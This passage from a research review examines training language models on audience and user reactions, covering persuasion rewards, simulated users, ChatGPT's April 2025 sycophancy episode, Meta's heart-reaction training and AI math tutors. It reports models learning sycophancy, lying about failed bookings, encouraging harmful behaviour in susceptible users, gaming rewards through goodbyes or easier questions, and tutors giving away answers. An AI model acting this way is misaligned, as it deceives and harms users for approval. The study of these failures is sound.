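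The reward also departs from the theory because it depends only on the listener's rating, not on whether the claim is true. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 cites a 2017 University of Washington study and a German school program that supposedly cut "bullying stigma" by 40%. Neither the listener nor the scoring checked whether the study or the program exists. Human participants in the political experiments could at least draw on what they knew.

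*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a later system that measures the simulated listener's belief after every turn and rewards the persuader for each change. This gives the persuader more information than a single score at the end, and it outperformed training on the final outcome alone. The skill transferred to other simulated listeners, but the evidence again comes from tests on models rather than people.

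### How well models predict people's reactions

There is evidence that language models can predict the results of experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, with and without each treatment, and compared the resulting differences with the real treatment effects. The correlation was strong even for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain it. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85.

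A reward model must rank similar texts written for the same purpose, which is harder. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, so a model can get a high correlation partly by predicting which kinds of treatment have large effects. Megastudies, which test many treatments against the same outcome, are closer to the reward model's task. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 of them, though GPT-4's predictions were still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts.

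GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary. If a simulator exaggerates every effect by the same factor, it still picks the best of ten drafts. In RL with a KL penalty, however, doubling every reward is equivalent to halving the penalty weight β, so the model moves further from its starting point than the real effects would justify.

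The errors vary by setting, so a constant correction wouldn't fix them. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites research in which a model's uncorrected predictions underestimated the real effect in Upworthy's headline tests, recovering only 39% of it.

Simulated people may be least reliable when the outcome is an action. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models, including the GPT-4o-mini that El and Zou used to simulate their audience, with 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging climate action. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. But their estimates of each treatment's effect were off by about 9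 points, twice the error of the regressions. The regressions were fitted to real participants' answers, which a developer who simulates an audience usually doesn't have.

The errors were largest for climate action. Among real participants, believing in climate change was only weakly correlated with acting on it (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 with a prompt based on a psychological theory. A simulator that overstates how closely actions follow beliefs would probably have failed to predict the mismatch between opinions and signatures in the petition experiments.

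More realistic answers don't guarantee better estimates of effects. Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, which made individual answers more accurate for all three models but worsened the estimates of treatment effects in eight of nine cases. Subtracting one group's average from another's removes an error that affects everyone equally, but it doesn't remove even a small error in how the model responds to the treatment.

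Adding personas doesn't reliably help either. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared a panel of ten personas with a single generic reader on Upworthy headlines, collecting the same number of scores from each. The panel ranked the headlines worse, according to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) built personas from surveys of 1,511 Serbians and had 27 models predict which posts each person would like or dislike. The models scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.36.

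Tailoring a message requires knowing how its effect differs between people or situations, and models are particularly poor at predicting these differences. In a study cited in *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

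### Transfer from simulated to real people

Predicting the results of past experiments is easier than supplying a reward, because nobody wrote those experiments' messages to exploit GPT-4's mistakes. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used RL to train copies of a small writing assistant, each against a different simulated user, and then tested the copies with 283 real people. Language models judged the simulated conversations and supplied the reward, so the simulated user determined only what the assistant had to respond to.

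One simulated user was an ordinary model told to play a person who wants help. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT models. The participants chatted with two assistants side by side about a blog post, a story or a personal statement, and picked the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
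|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

Training against the role-playing user raised the simulated score by 20 points but made no detectable difference to real people. The assistant whose training was useful reached almost the same score, so that score couldn't distinguish the two. Testing with the fine-tuned user did reveal the difference, which suggests that developers can inexpensively check a trained model by testing it on a simulated person not used in its training. This works only if the second simulator resembles people better than the first. Cheng and You's simulated listeners were all ordinary models told to play a part, so they could share the same faults.

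Simulated customers are probably too cooperative, so a sales model trained on them gets little practice with buyers who say "too expensive" and leave. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds simulated customers wordier, more polite and more uniform than real ones. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's.

On a benchmark of real requests, Suh and colleagues found no significant benefit from replacing the role-playing user with a larger, more capable model, while enlarging the fine-tuned user produced a better assistant. Giving the role-playing user personas, such as an impatient person, helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

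These results seem to conflict with El and Zou's human check, in which training on a role-playing audience did transfer, but the tasks were different. El and Zou's audience chose once between two finished texts, while the simulated users had to keep up a conversation for several turns, so small departures from human behavior could accumulate. Neither study measured purchases or votes.

Fine-tuning the simulator requires records of real behavior. Simulation was supposed to avoid the expense of collecting them, but developers can reuse existing data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies the models had not seen, their best model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before fine-tuning. Given Li and Ji's findings, that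 improvement doesn't guarantee more accurate treatment effects. Even a good simulator can become unreliable as training changes the other model's texts, so Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator during that process and starting each simulated conversation from a real one.

El and Zou point out that the audience may not always be human. If people let AI assistants shop for them, a language model will be reading the pitches, so training against one will closely match the conditions of use. A pitch with invented features would then have to fool the assistant instead of its owner, but the owner would still receive a watch case without those features.

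## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Training a chat assistant on its users' reactions can make it more popular without making it more useful, because people usually react before they find out whether a reply helped them. These reactions still seem natural to reward because an assistant, unlike an advertiser or a campaign, is supposed to serve the person reading its text. They are also free to collect, since users provide them by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

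### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and praised users whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

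OpenAI trains its updates with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

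An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on expected user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1). If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

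The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode isn't a clean test of training on user ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. In an A/B test that compared ratings, preferences and usage, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it.

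The A/B test used real people, so it is better evidence of popularity than a classifier's forecast. But it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward signal had trained the model to get. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI's expert testers chat with each model before its release. Some said the new one felt slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

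By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over bad behavior even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but did not explain in either statement how it would measure this.

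### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown in simulations that training on user approval could cause much worse behavior than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, and used other language models to play users and rate its replies. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single replies labeled good or bad. This makes KTO better suited to thumbs-up data than DPO, which needs pairs of replies. After each round of training, the updated model produced new conversations for the simulated users to rate.

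The researchers created four situations in which a harmful reply would earn a better rating:

- **Therapy-style chats.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to do it.
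- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, despite the model's earlier safety training. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment can't measure how often real users reward them. They acknowledge that most people seeking therapy wouldn't approve of being told to take drugs, so they ran the therapy experiment again with a mixture of users. Most had backgrounds suggesting that they were independent, and rated replies sensibly. The rest had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded harmful encouragement.

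Even when only 2% of users belonged to the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions of susceptible users didn't call them gullible but differed from those of other users in some other way.

Such a small share is enough because training optimizes the reply to each prompt separately. With perfect RL optimization, ratings from the other 98% therefore have no effect on how the model answers someone it can recognize as susceptible. A smaller group provides fewer examples, which slows learning but doesn't change the goal. If the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, the majority's ratings would protect susceptible users too, but an assistant that remembers past conversations has plenty of information for telling them apart. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users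 would have been 10 million people.

Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best on every task. In the therapy and political chats, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

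Standard tests would have missed much of this harmful behavior. Training often left the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't reduce the harmful behavior much. A benchmark can't measure how the model treats susceptible users unless it includes the descriptions associated with them, so a company would have to examine replies to the kinds of users it trained on.

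Asking the model to reason before replying didn't help either. It almost always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user.

### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's results from training on real users' reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart emoji, or "love reaction," to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one.

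The reward model forecast popularity well for ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts during live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the forecasts work for a model trained to raise that score.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, but they differed in the weight given to predicted hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

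| Version | Weight for hearts | Change in hearts (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 19%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% (19% to 37%) | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many. The aggressive version's gain is large enough that this probably doesn't matter, but the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

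The aggressive version tended to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user kept typing gibberish, it answered each message with "Bye!" and good wishes for the rest of the day. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, although users were probably reacting to the conversation rather than the farewell. Classifiers trained on Reddit threads can similarly attribute calm to a reply that didn't cause it.

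The extra goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. About 2 more replies in every 100 contained "bye," and if each was twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Shorter conversations may also have contributed. The researchers counted hearts per prompt, so if people sent fewer messages but left a heart at the end just as often, the rate would rise even though no more people were pleased.

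Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who left more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This association may not be causal, since users who like the chatbot are more likely both to leave hearts and to return. In the live test, the share of hearts rose by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if the association were causal and held for changes this small, the odds of returning would rise by about 0.02%.

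The reward for hearts also conflicted with other goals. The reward model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The researchers write that their method increased hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety," but the version with that increase lost 16% of its helpfulness score. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, which should discourage mid-conversation goodbyes.

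### Immediate approval and later benefit

A user who gets encouragement to quit a job can press thumbs-up within seconds but may not know for months whether quitting was wise. Approval given at once therefore depends on what the user expects to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this difference mathematically. In simplified form, a user who rates an assistant right after a conversation is estimating

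expected value = sum of (probability the user gives each outcome × value of that outcome)

An assistant can raise a user's estimate of how well things will turn out by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. To the customer, a suitable television is worth 1 point, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely says that one model has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the customer's expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0. Training on immediate ratings would therefore reward the lie, even though its value turns out to be −1 when the television arrives.

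Immediate ratings are more reliable when users can check a reply on the spot, for instance by running code. They are least reliable for advice about health, money or relationships, where the results take time to appear. Even a measure of performance can mislead if it is taken too early, as when an AI tutor raises practice scores but not exam scores.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators what happened before asking for a rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could hurt them, so the researchers simulate the outcomes. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). It works as follows:

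1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about some products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates the result, such as the customer discovering that the television doesn't have 8K.
3. An evaluator, also a language model in these experiments, compares two such interactions with knowledge of the results.
4. PPO or DPO trains the assistant on these preferences.

The researchers trained two small Llama models as shopping assistants, restaurant guides and course advisers. Training on immediate ratings made simulated users more satisfied but gave them worse results. Training on hindsight ratings improved both satisfaction and results.

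The researchers then tested two versions of the shopping assistant on 200 people, each of whom had to find a product that met a particular requirement. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and they could return it. All participants then rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
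|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score. The two assistants differed by 0.59 (95% interval about 0.4 to 0.8), but the test used only ten shopping scenarios, and other products might give different results.

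The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared them by customer ratings at the end of the chat would have found no difference, even though one led to far worse decisions.

The experiment tested hindsight under easy conditions. Participants spent none of their own money, read answers generated in advance, and learned the result within minutes from a table that listed every product's features. Simulated evaluators supplied the immediate ratings used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that real shoppers' ratings would have produced as much deception.

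No such table exists for the consequences of leaving a partner or confronting a boss, so a model would have to guess them. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in these guesses give the assistant no reason to deceive users, because the simulated facts don't depend on what it told them. That removes the incentive to lie about a television's resolution, but the assistant's advice still affects what the user does, so training can favor actions whose results the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that most people who confront their boss will get a raise, the assistant will learn to recommend confrontation. Li and Ji's comparison of simulated and real participants, in which the errors were largest for climate action, suggests this is a serious risk.

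### Trials that follow users for weeks

Several recent trials have measured real outcomes rather than simulated ones. The clearest test of sycophancy is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

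People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and more strongly intended to follow its advice than those who used the other versions. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, and the three versions had similar effects on mood. The difference in social satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so another trial would need to confirm it.

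Letting users choose an assistant's style might not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Whether people follow advice is also a poor measure of whether it helps them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, but their well-being was no better than the control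 group's. An assistant rewarded for advice that people follow could therefore score well without improving their well-being.

Chatbots designed to produce a specific later benefit have had modest success. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, they were still less distressed than a control group. Their distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points since the start of the trial, compared with 7.3 in the control group, but the difference was smaller than after a week, and only 173 people answered the one-month survey. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a longer trial in which a well-being chatbot slightly reduced students' loneliness and increased their sense of belonging.

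Trials also need a comparison group that uses a chatbot for just as long. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Changes in how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use, not from whether it had personal information about them. A company that tracked only users of its new personalized model could easily have attributed those changes to personalization.

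All of these trials used later outcomes to evaluate finished chatbots. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should also train on such outcomes and offer users at least one optional mode designed for their long-term well-being. Users could choose how much the assistant challenges them and could always overrule it. The researchers describe three possible sources of reward, from least to most expensive:

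- Scores for single replies, based on psychological research, such as whether a reply offers sympathy without endorsing the user's version of events.
- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- Comparisons of whole conversations according to how much users later regretted what they did.

The rewards that are easier to collect are proxies that training could exploit, as it did with the association between goodbyes and hearts. Later reports from users are closer to the real goal but contain little information about any particular reply. In the three-week trial, a randomly chosen user of the neutral version would be more satisfied with their social life than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one only about 56% of the time. That one comparison would also have to label all 12 of each user's conversations, and it would not show which replies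 mattered.

A large company could reduce some of this noise by surveying many users. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had answered a follow-up survey, OpenAI would have had 500,000 responses. Such surveys raise privacy concerns, so Anderson and colleagues would make the surveys optional and collect as little data as possible. Companies would also have to decide when to ask. Someone who leaves an unhappy marriage may feel worse after three weeks and better after two years, so a reward based on the earlier survey would teach the assistant to advise against leaving.

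## AI tutors steered toward what students learn

An exam can show within weeks whether a student learned to solve an equation. Schools already give exams, so tutoring is one of the few chatbot uses whose later benefit developers can measure at little cost. Students have to take the exam without the chatbot, because those who do well with its help don't always do well alone.

### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

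*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, covering about 15% of the math curriculum in three grades. One group solved practice problems with GPT Base, which resembled the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Another used GPT Tutor, which had a prompt designed to protect learning. GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A control group had only textbooks and similar resources. The students later took an exam without AI.

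Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared. If the control group had scored 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 in practice and close to 30 on the exam.

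A developer who saw only the practice scores would have considered both versions successful. The scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base but wrongly ranked GPT Base above no AI. Even GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades without a comparable gain on the exam.

PsyPost reports that most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time. Copying wrong answers, as well as skipping the work, may therefore have caused some of the harm. The teachers' input may also have made GPT Tutor more accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

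Hints don't always help students learn either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such studies, describes a trial at the Technical University of Munich. Programming students spent 90 minutes on an exercise with a tutor designed to guide them, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group without AI. On a supervised test without AI, students who had used the guiding tutor gained 0.07 standard deviations less than the control group, and students who had used ChatGPT gained 0.01 less. Either difference could easily be chance. The researchers analyzed only 275 of the 452 students they had randomized, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

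In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), people did better at math and reading with AI help, but then persisted less and did worse without it. *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of a statistics course, found that students who used a language model in a guided way averaged 70 on the final exam, compared with 56 for both unrestricted users and students who didn't use one. The guided users hadn't done consistently better in practice. The exam difference wasn't statistically significant, and students were grouped by how they actually used the model, so the guided users may have scored higher because they were more diligent.

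### Training a tutor on the student's next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small model to write replies that make a student's next answer more likely to be correct. They used MathDial, a collection of tutoring conversations in which crowdworkers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. They prepared the training data as follows:

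1. For each tutor turn, they collected four candidate replies, one each from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two small Llama models.
2. A model called LLMKT, which forecasts students' answers from the conversation so far, estimated the probability that the student would answer correctly after each candidate.
3. GPT-4o graded each candidate from 1 to 10 on teaching quality. Its rubric covered accuracy, progress, identifying the mistake, giving a useful hint, withholding the final answer and encouraging the student.
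4. The researchers rescaled the grade to run from 0 to 1 and combined the two numbers.

score = λ × (probability of a correct answer) + (1 − λ) × (teaching grade)

With λ at 0.5, both parts count equally. Two candidate replies formed a preference pair when their scores differed by more than 0.1, with the higher-scoring reply preferred. Scarlatos and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then trained it with DPO on 9,662 pairs.

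In one of their examples, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and a student forgets to subtract what she paid. The human tutor told the student to remember the cost and try again. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total. The trained model asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" LLMKT estimated the chance of a correct answer at 33% after the human tutor's reply, 59% after GPT-4o's and 84% after the trained model's. GPT-4o rated the teaching in both machine-written replies 10 out of 10, so their combined scores would be about 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a pair.

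Because the tutor chooses the question the student answers, it can raise the reward by asking something easier. Splitting a problem into manageable steps is often good teaching, but a student who can divide 50 by 2 may still not know why the cost matters. The rubric discourages trivial questions only when GPT-4o detects them.

On test conversations, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% for the trained model, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. The trained model's teaching grade was 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. LLMKT and GPT-4o supplied both these scores and the training data, so the evaluation shares the bias found in Hong and colleagues' counterspeech experiment. LLMKT would assign a correct answer from the MathDial test set a higher probability than an incorrect one about 76% of the time. Those answers came from GPT-3.5 playing a student, so even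 a perfect forecast would not show how a child would respond.

Two university students also compared replies at 50 points in ten conversations, without knowing who wrote them. They ranked the trained model's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer, with an average rank of 1.75, compared with 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. But the students barely agreed with each other: their rank correlation was 0.06, meaning they put a given pair of replies in the same order only about 53% of the time. Their agreement with LLMKT was hardly better, so the ratings provide almost no support for the forecasts.

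Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation. Research with people gives some reason to doubt that a correct next answer indicates lasting learning. In Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues' *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get their next attempt right. But gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant, appeared mainly when students also had to get several answers right in a row, and were mostly on material they had practiced.

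### Penalizing tutors that give away the answer

A method that scores each reply by the next answer can't reward a question that pays off several turns later. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used RL to reward whole conversations instead. Their tutor, a Qwen model with seven billion weights, discussed math problems with a simulated student, an unmodified copy of Llama 3.1 8B. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again several times. The reward was

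reward = share of correct answers − penalty

where the penalty applied only if a language model acting as judge found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly. The researchers trained the tutor with GRPO, using eight conversations per problem.

The size of the penalty for telling students the answer determines what the tutor learns. Suppose students answer correctly 95% of the time when the tutor tells them the answer and 60% of the time when it gives good hints. Telling then earns a higher reward unless the penalty exceeds 0.35. The results on 500 new problems show the same conflict between getting more correct answers and not giving the answer away.

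| Tutor | Rise in correct answers, in points | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The rise in correct answers doesn't measure learning, because the simulated student could still see the whole conversation, including the tutor's help, when it tried again. The measure is therefore similar to the practice scores in Turkey, and LearnLM's low figure is weak evidence that it teaches badly.

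Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test to remove this advantage. Their simulated student had to solve a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It could see its own earlier messages, but the researchers replaced everything the tutor had written with a placeholder. They calculated the gain as

gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

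so a student who improves from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. A conversation in which the tutor made a factual error or handed over the solution received a fixed penalty whatever the gain.

The new test alone did not stop the tutor from giving answers away. When Macina and colleagues removed the penalties from their smallest model's training, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalties. The measured gain was nearly the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Giving away the solution no longer helped, but it didn't hurt either, so training did not discourage it. The simulated student could also copy the tutor's reasoning into its own messages, which remained visible during the test.

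The measured rate at which a tutor gives away answers also depends heavily on how it is judged. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the Qwen model gave away answers in 29% of conversations before any training. Macina and colleagues measured 93% for the same model and 83% for the tutor trained in the earlier project. They used a different judge and different instructions, under which a tutor also failed if it left the student only trivial work. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared.

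The largest tutor, with 27 billion weights, asked students to justify their reasoning in 22% of its moves, up from 9% before training, although it wasn't explicitly rewarded for this. But it stopped assigning independent work altogether. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help as a student improves, which benefits the student over many problems. The reward came at the end of a conversation about one problem, too soon to reflect this benefit.

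### Simulated students trained on real mistakes

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out in a review of the field that training and testing tutors both depend on believable simulated students. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated student more realistic by training it on moves people had played on the chess site Lichess. They then used it to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a player's mistake, the simulated student chose a new move, and a chess engine measured the improvement.

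Eight competitive chess players judged 90.5% of the resulting advice free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before RL and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. This suggests that an unrealistic student can make training harmful, but the reward based on real players also included separate scores for teaching style and for describing the board correctly, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. The score for describing the board probably accounts for much of the gain in accuracy.

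The simulated players were also less realistic in how they responded to advice than in the mistakes they made. The mistakes came from real games, but a language model wrote the advice in the training data afterward. The simulator learned to respond with the engine's recommended move, whereas real players often misunderstand advice or ignore it. Yang and colleagues describe the tutor as a proof of concept, and they didn't test whether anyone who used it got better at chess.

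### Google's tutor in British classrooms

Google and Eedi, a British math-learning platform, tested LearnLM in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive prewritten hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. Each time one of these 74 needed help, they were randomly assigned either a human tutor writing alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM.

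| Share of students who succeeded | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after getting help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

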